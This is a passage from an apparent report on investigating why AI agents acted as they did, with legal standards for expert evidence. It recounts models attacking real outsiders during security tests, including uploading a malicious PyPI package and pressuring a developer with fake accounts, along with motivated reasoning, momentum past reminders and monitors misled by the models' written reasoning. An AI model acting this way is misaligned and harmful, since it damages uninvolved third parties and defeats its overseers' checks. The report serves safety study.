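2. Insert a question, as if a person had interrupted the run.
3. Have the same model answer many times.
4. Classify the answers and count them.

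Unlike a witness, a model questioned about its action has no memory of why it acted beyond what is in the transcript. It reads the transcript up to the cut and generates an answer that fits both the transcript and the question. If the transcript contains the word "confirmed", the model can repeat that as its reason.

An explanation that starts from the action can justify it without describing the process that led to it. *Recon* (2026), a paper on modelling people's choices, illustrates this with the example of a person who orders orange juice. "I was thirsty" and "I like orange juice" both fit the order, and someone who knows only what the person ordered can write either.

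When a model reads the same transcript again, it recomputes its internal vectors for the earlier text, and its answer can draw on them. The answer might then reflect something about the model's earlier processing that isn't in the words. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites experiments in which models could detect concepts that researchers had inserted into their internal activity. In one experiment, signs of the detection were visible inside the model even when the model wrote that it had noticed nothing. So an answer may contain information about the model's inner state, but an investigator can't tell from the answer alone whether it does.

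#### How wording changes the answers

This table gives invented examples of what could happen if the investigator cuts the transcript just before step 17 and asks the accounts agent about the bank details in three ways.

| Question | Answers claiming that someone had checked with the supplier |
|---|---|
| Who confirmed the new account with the supplier? | 64 of 100 |
| What do you know about this supplier's bank details? | 31 of 100 |
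| Which step, if any, contains a check with the supplier? | 5 of 100 |

The log contains no such check, so all of these claims are false. The first question assumes that someone confirmed the account, and most of the answers accept that assumption. The last question directs the model back to the record. An investigator who asked only the first question could report that the agent sincerely believed there had been a check, and one who asked only the last could report that it knew there hadn't been one.

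Real models' answers also depend on how they are questioned. Anthropic found that asking a model "What's going on?" often got a different answer from asking directly whether it was connected to the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when told that its answer was private. In the test where agents could cheat at guessing a secret number, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2 Thinking whether reading the file was legitimate. It said yes 80% of the time when they continued the run and asked about its own conduct, and never when they asked in the third person.

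Asking a model in general terms what it would do is even less reliable. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) described situations to models and compared their predictions with their behaviour. Asking a model about itself had almost no predictive power, scoring +0.04, while asking about AI assistants in general scored +0.16. The models' answers therefore seem to reflect common beliefs about AI more than knowledge of themselves. The models also described their own behaviour as less harmful than it was. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models' ratings of their own wordiness didn't predict how many words they wrote.

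Despite these two studies, questioning a model inside the transcript may still be useful, because there it has the actual events in front of it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, found that a monitor did better when it could also read the model's reasoning in response to follow-up questions. The monitor was trying to work out what the model had done, and it didn't have to accept the model's explanation.

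#### Controls

An investigator can reduce these problems, mostly by treating the questions as an experiment:

- Write several versions of each question before seeing any answers, including an open one that suggests no cause, and report the results for all of them.
- If the question offers options, change their order. *Don't Ask* cites evidence that the order and labels of options affect answers, and that models give more socially acceptable answers when they can tell that someone is assessing them.
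- Ask the same questions about a run where the truth is known, such as an old payment for which the company really did phone the supplier. If the agent claims a check equally often in both runs, its claims mean nothing.
- Cut the transcript at several points. Anthropic found that repeated answers from the same point resemble one another so closely that collecting more of them adds little precision.
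- Show the email to a fresh copy of the model without the rest of the run, and ask whether it confirms the change. This tests whether the model can recognise weak evidence when it hasn't already committed itself.

Anthropic used a language model to classify the answers. Anthropic is more confident in the differences between conditions than in the percentages, because the same model scored the answers in each condition.

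### How much weight the reasoning can bear

Some researchers regard the reasoning text as the best source available. Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers more than its experiments with edited transcripts or its tools for reading the model's internal activity, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a reason to prefer them, but not evidence that they are accurate. OpenAI's tests provide stronger support, because monitors with access to Astra's reasoning did substantially better than monitors with access only to its actions. Taylor, a researcher at the AI Security Institute, wrote in a personal capacity that models that deliberately misbehave can usually be caught, for example through their reasoning or because they admit it.

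Others stress that an agent's reasoning isn't enough evidence by itself, and Anthropic's experience supports them. Based on what its models had written, Anthropic said in July 2026 that they had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It later said it should not have made such a strong claim on that basis.

The two sides mostly have evidence about different claims. OpenAI's monitors had to detect whether an agent did something, such as cheating, and one revealing phrase can be enough for that. Explaining why an agent acted requires finding the actual cause in its reasoning, and the planted hints and the surveillance emails show that the cause often isn't there. The reasoning is therefore good evidence that an agent noticed a warning or made a plan, and a good source of ideas to test, but poor evidence that nothing else influenced the agent.

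The case for relying on it is also weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many properties that make it possible to monitor models are declining, some faster than the institute had expected.

In the invented case, the investigator can say from the log and the reasoning that the agent wrote "confirmed" before it paid and that no recorded step checked the change. To say that the agent paid because it believed the change was confirmed, the investigator also needs reruns in which that belief is absent and the payments stop.

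## How the methods performed in two real investigations

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during two sets of security tests. Anthropic investigated both, and the UK AI Security Institute separately investigated the second. Unlike the team that investigated the Hugging Face attack, the investigators in both cases could rerun the model that had acted.

### Anthropic's July account

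On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 runs of capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

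In the worst incident, Mythos 5 read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a Python package whose name nobody had registered. Mythos 5 registered the name on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages, and uploaded malicious code under it. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all probably belonging to security firms that scan new software. One of these systems leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter the firm's live database.

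The July account attributed the attacks to the models' stated belief that their targets were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation on September 9 and now describes two faults. One is biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to pursue the task even when doing so could cause harm.

The July search also missed an incident, which Anthropic found in August while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

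### Did the evidence support the stated belief?

Anthropic showed each tool output from the PyPI run in isolation to fresh copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs probably real. In the original run, the model's reasoning treated the outputs as simulated in 72% of cases and did not address whether they were real in 27%. It clearly treated them as evidence of the real internet in only three cases, about 1%.

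The gap is very large, but bias may not explain all of it. The fresh copies had not read the prompt, which said there was no internet access. That false statement gave the original model a legitimate reason to think it was in a simulation. The copies also had to answer the question, which the original model could skip. A rerun that kept the prompt and removed only the model's earlier reasoning would give a fairer comparison.

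Anthropic also cut the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. About 88% of its answers were yes around action 70 of 1,881, shortly after it committed to the upload. By action 250 the figure was about 15%. It fell almost to zero after the first context compaction and stayed there while the model published the package, then jumped to about 40% after the second compaction. These sudden changes suggest that the summaries produced by compaction affected the answers.

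When the model conceded some risk in an answer, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the concession and said its environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

### Did the belief produce the attack?

These results cast doubt on how the model had reached its stated belief. To find out whether the belief affected the attack, Anthropic had to change the belief and see what the model did.

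The investigators reran Mythos 5 for five turns from action 67, just before the model committed to the upload. In some reruns they edited the preceding tool output to include evidence that the system was real, such as a genuine security certificate, and in others they added evidence that it was a simulation.

| Evidence added | Reasoning said the target might be real | Model acted outside the test environment |
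|---|---|---|
| None | about 11% | about 45% |
| Of a real system | 88% | about 45% |
| Of a simulation | almost never | about 45% |

The evidence changed what the model wrote but barely changed its actions. Reruns from action 58, before the model had done anything harmful, also showed no clear effect on its actions. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought the target was simulated, it should have attacked less often when it reasoned that the target might be real.

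Anthropic got a different result with a stronger edit, adding one line to a tool's output to tell the model that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Uploads by the original route fell to 0%, although in 22% of reruns the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

So the idea of a simulation did play some part. Perhaps Mythos 5 needed to be able to call its target simulated, but with very little evidence. This is much weaker than Anthropic's claim in July, and it puts more of the responsibility on the model.

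#### The position of a reminder

Anthropic also inserted a message reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It placed the message at different distances before points where the model had taken harmful actions.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

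A few turns of the model's own activity weakened the effect of a clear instruction. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and also found it in the other two runs it studied in depth.

Investigators therefore need to report both the wording of an inserted sentence and where they inserted it. In the invented case, the rule about confirming a change of bank details is in the standing instructions, far from the payment at step 17. Suppose a reminder placed directly before step 17 stopped nearly all the payments. This would show that a late reminder could have prevented the loss, but not that the same reminder at step 6 would have worked or that the original instructions were unclear.

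### The other two models

An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule, and then broke into a neighbouring system. When it recognised the name of a real company, it declared the company out of scope and stopped. The July account described recognising a real target and stopping unprompted as the behaviour Anthropic most wanted to see, according to an excerpt in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*.

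Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten actions. The model stopped in only 5.5% of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been lucky. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictional one, so the name seemed to matter. It always stopped when Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real.

A rate of 5.5% over ten actions doesn't show what would have happened in a longer run. If each further stretch of ten actions had the same independent chance of ending the attack, the model would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. But its decisions may not be independent, because a model that has justified ignoring one warning may do the same with the next. Anthropic says it doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

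The exercise itself also contributed to the break-in. Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason, then reran the exercise from the point where the model's target disappeared. The model gave up within four turns in every rerun. The lack of this option in the original instructions could therefore be a but-for cause of the break-in.

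Claude Opus 4.7, the third model, had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. The model had openly called the company real in its reasoning, so Anthropic expected that more evidence of this would make no difference. Adding a domain registration record barely changed the share of reruns in which the model touched the company's system, from 69% to about 67%. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the share to about 23%, and most of that contact was harmless reading of pages or data. An explicit prohibition in a message from the operator cut it to zero.

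Opus 4.7's attack seems to have depended on an assumption that it had permission. It said it was authorised in 75% of answers, but when Anthropic asked who had authorised it, the model always conceded that its actions were not permitted. The July explanation covered all three models, although the evidence that would stop one of them had no effect on another.

### Looking inside the model

Anthropic also used two interpretability tools to look for signs that the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. Both tools work on activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes each token.

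A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a paragraph of English meant to describe it. Anthropic examined 234 actions in the PyPI run where Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated. In 44 of them (19%), the NLA's description contained a signal that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did.

The template lens, or T-lens, compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word in a large collection of text. If the two are similar, the model may be representing something related to that word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The difference could mean the model was less certain than it sounded.

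Anthropic calls these results weak and inconclusive, for good reasons. An NLA's output can include made-up details. The T-lens gives a score for a single word, which is hard to interpret, and the difference between 11.6% and 8.2% is small. Anthropic treats the tools' results as meaningful evidence mainly when both tools point to similar concepts.

The NLA's descriptions of motive were also hard to interpret. In 103 of 2,430 answers that called the model's actions harmless, the NLA repeatedly produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic itself notes that the model was writing a justification, so these phrases may describe only the text, not the model's motive.

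For the internal research model, the NLA found similar signals in 10 of 210 answers where the model wrote that it wouldn't attack a real target and then carried on. It found no reliable signal in answers where the model acknowledged that the targets were real and stopped. Anthropic doesn't say how many answers were in this second group. If there were only 15 (the remainder of the original 225), a signal with the same frequency would be absent from all of them about half the time by chance.

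### Searching the training for a cause

Usually only a developer can investigate how a model came to behave as it did. Anthropic searched for biased reasoning in its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Its classifier flagged milder forms in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. The rate did not rise, which is some evidence that the rewards did not consistently encourage such reasoning.

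On some computer-use tasks, Mythos 5 had justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that the website was simulated. It did this more often early in training than late, but even late in training it did so more often than most other recent models. Some of these tasks were faulty and had no intended solution, much like some of the exercises in the incidents.

Anthropic also found that its choice between two versions of Mythos 5 probably contributed. It had trained one version on extra tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. In one such task, a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible, and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse in safety tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

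Later, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from the middle of its training and continued training it on a broader set of these tasks. Anthropic then scored the reasoning of both final models from 1 (least biased) to 10 (most biased).

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Shared starting point | about 5.2 |
| Mythos 5 as released | about 4.1 |
| Trained with more of the extra tasks | about 2.8 |

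This is close to a but-for test of training, since both models had the same starting point. But the test measured biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, and nobody has shown that the alternative model would have left PyPI alone. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the tasks was a mistake. It concludes that it found no definitive root cause, which seems a fair reading of these results.

### How far to trust each method

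Anthropic still trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, but its own results suggest a different ranking for finding causes. The July explanation came from reading the chain of thought, and edited reruns did the most to overturn it.

Reruns also have problems. In the longer reruns, a Claude model made up the tool outputs. The transcript before the restart point also contained the agent's earlier misconduct, which may have made further misconduct more likely.

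An experiment with Anthropic's monitoring system, which uses a language model, shows how an agent's reasoning can mislead anyone who reads its log. The system flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the chain of thought, because references to a simulation led it to classify the actions as acceptable. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. But the system found the internal research model's incident only because that model's reasoning described the harm, and the actions alone did not raise a flag. An investigator who uses a model to search logs should run it both with and without the reasoning.

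### The UK AI Security Institute incident

The second set of attacks took place in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, the Institute ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs.

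The Institute had deliberately left internet access on and had not told the models to avoid using it. It was more cautious than Anthropic had been five days earlier about what the agent believed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the Institute as unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed in a fictional scenario.

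In the most serious run, Mythos 5 decided that it could reach its target through a GitHub project belonging to a real developer with no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. The developer never did, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

#### Editing the summary

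*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the Institute's experiments. The researchers created a compaction summary of the run just before Mythos 5 submitted its code, edited the summary, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. The model then had only the summary to work from, so one edit could change what it knew about the developer without leaving an unedited copy elsewhere in the context.

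In their edits, the researchers added up to 16 clarifications. For example, they stated that the developer's account had existed long before the exercise, that it had turned up only through a keyword search, and that the attack would affect real people. In separate tests, they asked the model whether the attack would cause harm and whether it was in scope.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 clarifications in place, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting runs in which it only prepared the next stage. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs (95% interval about 4–30%).

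The original summary called real people "personas" and used the word "sim". The researchers replaced these words in all their experiments, and Mythos 5 still continued. The words were therefore not necessary for it to continue from that point, though they may have influenced it earlier in the original run.

Differences between the two tests may explain why this result seems to conflict with the PyPI case, where one unambiguous line stopped every upload by the original route. Anthropic put its line in a recent tool output, before Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, whereas the Institute put its clarifications in a long summary, after the model had tried to trick the developer into running malicious code. The edited summary also still listed the malicious submission among the next steps. Removing that plan while keeping the clarifications would show how much of the model's behavior came from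 following its own notes.

The gap between the models' answers and their actions also depended on the question. In situations where they continued attacking, six of the seven models in the main comparison often answered yes when asked whether the attack would harm a real person. Only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap when asked whether the developer was real.

#### Reasons that don't support the conclusion

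The Institute also examined how Mythos 5 justified calling the developer simulated. Its researchers listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often they appeared in the models' answers. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the developer's project. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file doesn't indicate whether the developer was real. In 34% of its answers, Mythos 5 argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the developer was the intended solution.

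Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Claude models, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain them. Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, which is essentially what Anthropic calls biased reasoning. But they based their list of invalid arguments on answers they had already seen, so it may cover Mythos 5's mistakes better than those of other models.

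As the attack went on, Mythos 5 more often said that the developer was simulated. The researchers also tested whether new evidence could explain this. They gave Opus 5 the tool calls and results from 25 runs, without the agent's reasoning, and asked whether they showed a link between the developer and the exercise. Opus 5 found evidence against a link in 18 runs and evidence for a link in one. Mythos 5 had become more confident in its claim even though the new evidence was mostly against it.

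When the researchers used summaries of the reasoning instead of the original text, they unexpectedly found refusals to continue in 15–45% of transcripts, depending on the model, and in the transcript of the original incident. They believe the model writing the summaries was refusing its own task. Someone who had only the summary could easily have reported that Mythos 5 had decided to stop and then attacked anyway.

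### Why newer models attacked less often

Anthropic analysed the worst run from the Institute's incident in depth, then the other eight. The Institute reran the worst run several times and added 100 simulated scenarios. XenoSpectrum reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model and newer models much less aggressive, but disagreed about why. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped, while the Institute said the newer models may have behaved well because they suspected a test.

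The table compares results from the Institute's scenarios with those of a similar test that Anthropic had published in September.

| Model | Institute: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: took a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Both tests show a large improvement after Mythos 5, but they give different rates of misbehaviour for the newer models. Part of the difference is that Anthropic also counted acts such as faking an identity. Anthropic's test also used a model to try to provoke bad behaviour.

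A model may attack because it thinks its surroundings are simulated and expects no harm, or hold back because it thinks someone is testing its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues found suspicion of being tested in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, and much more often in the newer Claude models. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but it stated in 89% that its tool results were fabricated, so it is unclear whether it would do the same on a real network.

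Anthropic's training experiment supports its side of the argument, because more practice with limits reduced biased reasoning. But the test scenarios were also simulated, and some of the extra training tasks resembled them, so a model could have learned to recognise this kind of test. The Institute's more cautious position is therefore better supported for now.

To settle the question, researchers would have to make the same model more or less suspicious that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Writing about the later Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of this effect. Anthropic's internal readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of that model's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

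### What a developer can settle about its own model

Anthropic searched its training data, trained an alternative version of Mythos 5 and examined the model's activations, none of which an outsider could have done without its help. The Institute, by contrast, says its evidence about training is indirect because it lacked information about how the developers had trained their models.

Several methods and two organisations now support the finding that Mythos 5 explained away evidence of real targets. This makes it much stronger than the July explanation, which rested on one. But nobody has independently confirmed the findings about training, and Anthropic has an interest in concluding that its newer models have improved.

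The two investigations were also not fully independent. The Institute worked closely with Anthropic, and the teams discussed their findings. Both teams relied on Claude models to classify text and simulate tools, and the Institute used Opus 5 to judge answers from several models, including Opus 5 itself. If Claude models tend to overlook the same thing, both investigations could have missed it.

METR is meant to provide an outside check. Its agreement with Anthropic covers all four incidents and runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR can see transcripts from outside the incident period and talk to Anthropic's staff, who may share confidential information. The Institute is also giving METR its transcripts for an independent review. None of the results above comes from METR.

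Anthropic has published the PyPI transcript, so anyone can check the company's interpretation of the model's reasoning. But outside experts would need special access to repeat the reruns, because Anthropic found that the safeguards on its released models block the exercise within the first 7,000 tokens.

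## Whether a court would accept the findings as expert evidence

Anthropic could withdraw its July explanation when later experiments contradicted it, but a court can't easily reopen a judgment. Judges therefore examine the methods behind technical evidence before they rely on it or let a jury hear it. No court appears to have ruled on resampling, ablation or any other method of tracing an agent's action, but the general rules on expert evidence give a fair idea of how a court would treat each method.

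### Expert evidence in US federal courts

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers expert testimony. The party calling the expert must show the judge that each of these is more likely than not:

- The expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a fact.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- The testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods.
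- The expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

A 2023 amendment added the "more likely than not" standard to the text. Many courts had been leaving these requirements for the jury to weigh, according to the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules. The amendment also reworded the last requirement to stress that an opinion must not go further than the method allows. Suppose an expert in the invented case has removed the note and the email only together, never separately. Even if the reruns were done perfectly, they don't support an opinion that the email alone led to the payment, and the judge could exclude that opinion.

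Judges assess whether a method is reliable using factors from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. They consider whether the method has been tested and has passed peer review, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. A method can pass without satisfying every factor. Some state courts still use the older Frye test, which depends on general acceptance alone and is therefore harder for a new method to pass.

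The log must also be authenticated, which is a separate requirement and much easier to meet. Under Rule 901, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. Under Rule 902, a written certificate from a qualified person can replace live testimony for computer-generated records and for copied data. Certificates for copied data usually rely on matching hash values. A company that kept tamper-evident logs should meet these requirements easily. But the Committee stresses that a certificate for computer output doesn't establish that the output is reliable.

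The rule against hearsay, which restricts the use of statements made outside court, probably doesn't help the opposing side either. The Committee considers it unlikely to apply to AI output, because hearsay is remedied by cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The opposing side would have to challenge the word "confirmed" at step 14 in another way, such as by using the reruns.

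### AI output with no expert behind it

Several tracing methods use one AI model to analyse another. If an expert relies on such a tool, Rule 702 requires the expert to show that it is reliable. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin sees a gap when the witness is not an expert, because no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. In the invented case, an accounts manager could paste the log into a chatbot and testify that it identified the email as the cause.

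The Committee's proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The original draft covered all "machine-generated" evidence, which most commenters thought too broad. The May 2026 redraft covers AI output that a party offers without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to the same opinion from a witness. The party would have to meet the same four requirements and give the other side reasonable notice. Ordinarily, it would also have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

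The redraft defines artificial intelligence broadly enough to include the accounts agent. But the rule probably wouldn't apply to a log entry recording a €48,000 payment, because that isn't something an expert would give an opinion on. It would apply to a log-reading model's conclusion that step 14 was decisive, because that conclusion is an opinion.

The draft note that accompanies the rule is useful to an investigator whatever happens to the rule, because it lists what a judge should look at:

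- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case
- what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether others can reproduce or audit its output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it
- whether the opposing side and independent evaluators have access to the system
- whether the opposing side has enough information about how and why it works.

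According to the note, a judge should usually exclude a system's result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, unless validation studies show a low error rate. This would be a serious problem for log-reading models, whose measured error rates are high.

Rule 707 may never take effect. The Committee voted 8–1 to publish the first draft in May 2025, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and public comment closed in February 2026, according to *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* by the US law firm Proskauer. In May 2026 the Committee decided not to seek comment on the redraft until it had consulted technology experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes a symposium planned for October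 on whether the rule is necessary. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The Committee also has a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve. A party alleging that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to produce evidence of this, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The draft covers text, so it could arguably apply to a transcript that an agent had falsified, like those in the Hugging Face investigation. A party could not trigger the rule just by arguing that agents sometimes falsify logs.

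### Rulings so far

The most similar decisions came from state trial courts in 2024. In two of them, Puloka and Weber, judges applied the Frye test and found that the AI-generated evidence lacked general acceptance (papers for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025). The evidence in Puloka, a murder case in Washington State, was a phone video that an expert had enhanced with AI software.

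Weber, a New York case about a trust, is closer to attribution because an expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check a calculation of damages. He couldn't remember what he had asked it. The judge put one question about the calculation to Copilot on three court computers and got three slightly different answers, which counted against its reliability. An expert who reruns an agent will probably face the same objection. They can reply that they are measuring the differences between reruns, but this holds only if they have kept every input and report every result.

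Disputes over AI conclusions offered without an expert seem to be rare so far. A witness at a January 2026 hearing searched the case law and found no attempt to use generative AI's conclusions this way (US Courts, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the Committee that the problem is already occurring, especially in criminal cases. Both accounts could be right, since many trial rulings never reach a searchable database.

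### The English presumption and the Horizon cases

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone relying on a computer's output in an English criminal court to show that the computer was operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission recommended repealing the section, and Parliament did so. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless someone produces evidence to the contrary. Once someone shows that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on its output has to prove that the software was working.

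The Post Office relied on this presumption when it prosecuted sub-postmasters, who ran its branches, over money that its Horizon accounting software recorded as missing. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of them. The 2019 judgment in *Bates v Post Office* established that defects in Horizon could create apparent shortfalls, according to GRIP's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*. GRIP also describes a 1995 letter in which the Post Office told the Law Commission that it would struggle to prosecute unless courts presumed computer evidence to be accurate.

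A sub-postmaster could challenge the presumption only with evidence of faults, and the Post Office and its supplier held most of that evidence. According to DIGIT, the government's view is that the injustices came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which changing the presumption would not prevent. That is true, but when disclosure fails, the presumption determines which side loses for lack of evidence.

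The company in the invented case could be in the same position as the sub-postmasters. If the model's provider said that the model had been working normally, the company would need evidence of a fault, but the provider has the model. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, a briefing note by researchers on Bentham's Gaze, says that the presumption matters in payment disputes as well as in the Horizon cases.

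"Operating correctly" is also hard to define for an agent. At step 14, all the software may have run as designed while the model wrote something false. A court could reasonably presume that the log recorded the right time and amount. But presuming that the agent's statements were true would repeat the Horizon mistake in a worse form, because a language model can produce false statements without malfunctioning.

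#### Where reform stands

Between January and April 2025, the government asked for views on the presumption, expressly including its application to AI and algorithms. It had apparently not published a summary of the responses by September 2026. In its response, the UK research project PROBabLE Futures (2025) proposed three tiers of scrutiny, with a separate tier for complex probabilistic systems, and a heavier burden on the prosecution and its experts.

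In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed reinstating section 69, as Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. Her revised amendment in March would have abolished the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment. According to Hansard, Lord Arbuthnot had the impression that the minister preferred to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules.

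The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) agreed in June that its rules can't determine whether expert evidence is admissible in criminal cases, which remains a matter for the common law. New rules could still require earlier disclosure or a fair chance to challenge a system. In the March debate, Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a computer error could prove it without proper access to the system, according to Hansard. The same problem arises with agents, and neither the amendment nor the rules would fully solve it.

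A dispute between the company and its insurer would be a civil case, but most of this debate concerns criminal trials. In English civil courts, a party needs the court's permission to call an expert, whose duty to the court overrides any duty to the client. Other countries are stricter about computer evidence. Lord Arbuthnot quoted a letter in which the minister said that French criminal courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that German ones require systems to meet formal test protocols.

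### How the methods would fare

This table applies the Daubert factors to each method. "Good" means an expert could probably present the result as proof of the claim in the last column. "Fair" means whether an expert could do so would depend on how well they had tested the method on similar runs. "Poor" means the method can guide an investigation but shouldn't be used to support a finding. These ratings are judgements about the evidence, not predictions of any particular ruling.

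| Method | Testing and error rate | Standards and acceptance | Grade | Claim it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the log | Anyone with the log can repeat it; errors are rare for distinctive values such as account numbers | Established in computer forensics | Good | The false number was in the note and the email, and no recorded step checked it |
| Language models as log readers | Right about half the time on short logs and a quarter on long ones | None; experts often disagree about the right answer | Poor | None |
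| Reruns of the same model | Chance error is easy to calculate; errors from simulated tools are not | Standard statistics, but no agreed procedure | Fair to good | From step 7, the agent pays in about 60% of reruns |
| Ablation with reruns | As above, and the choice of replacement text adds uncertainty | As above | Fair to good | Removing both texts lowers the rate from about 60% to 4% |
| Ablation scores without reruns | Tested mostly on planted attacks; can miss duplicated sources | None | Poor | None; the scores suggest what to remove |
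| Attention and gradients | Tested mostly on planted text; some versions do very badly | Disputed since 2019 | Poor | None; the scores suggest what to test |
| Written reasoning | Often omits known influences | No agreed way to interpret it | Good for the words, poor for the cause | The agent wrote "confirmed" before it paid |
| Later questioning | Answers change with the wording; error rate unknown | None | Poor | The model gives these answers to these questions |

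Reruns are better expert evidence than the internal scores because a judge can understand them without knowing how a language model works. The expert changed one thing, ran the agent 100 times and counted the payments, and the opposing expert can do the same. The scores are faster to produce, but speed matters less at trial than during the investigation.

Peer review will be a weak point for almost all of these methods. Most of those designed for agents date from 2025 or 2026, so few people outside the original teams have tried to reproduce the results. An expert can partly make up for this by relying on old techniques, such as random sampling and control groups, and using the new ones only to choose what to test.

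The grade for reruns also holds only if the expert has access to the model that acted. An expert who used a stand-in would have trouble meeting the requirement for sufficient facts or data, because the results describe a different model. Opinions about training raise the same problem. Ezell and colleagues recount that when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in 2025, OpenAI could say only that several changes may have contributed together. An outside expert without the training records has no basis for a firmer opinion about the accounts agent.

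### Why benchmark accuracy isn't the error rate for an incident

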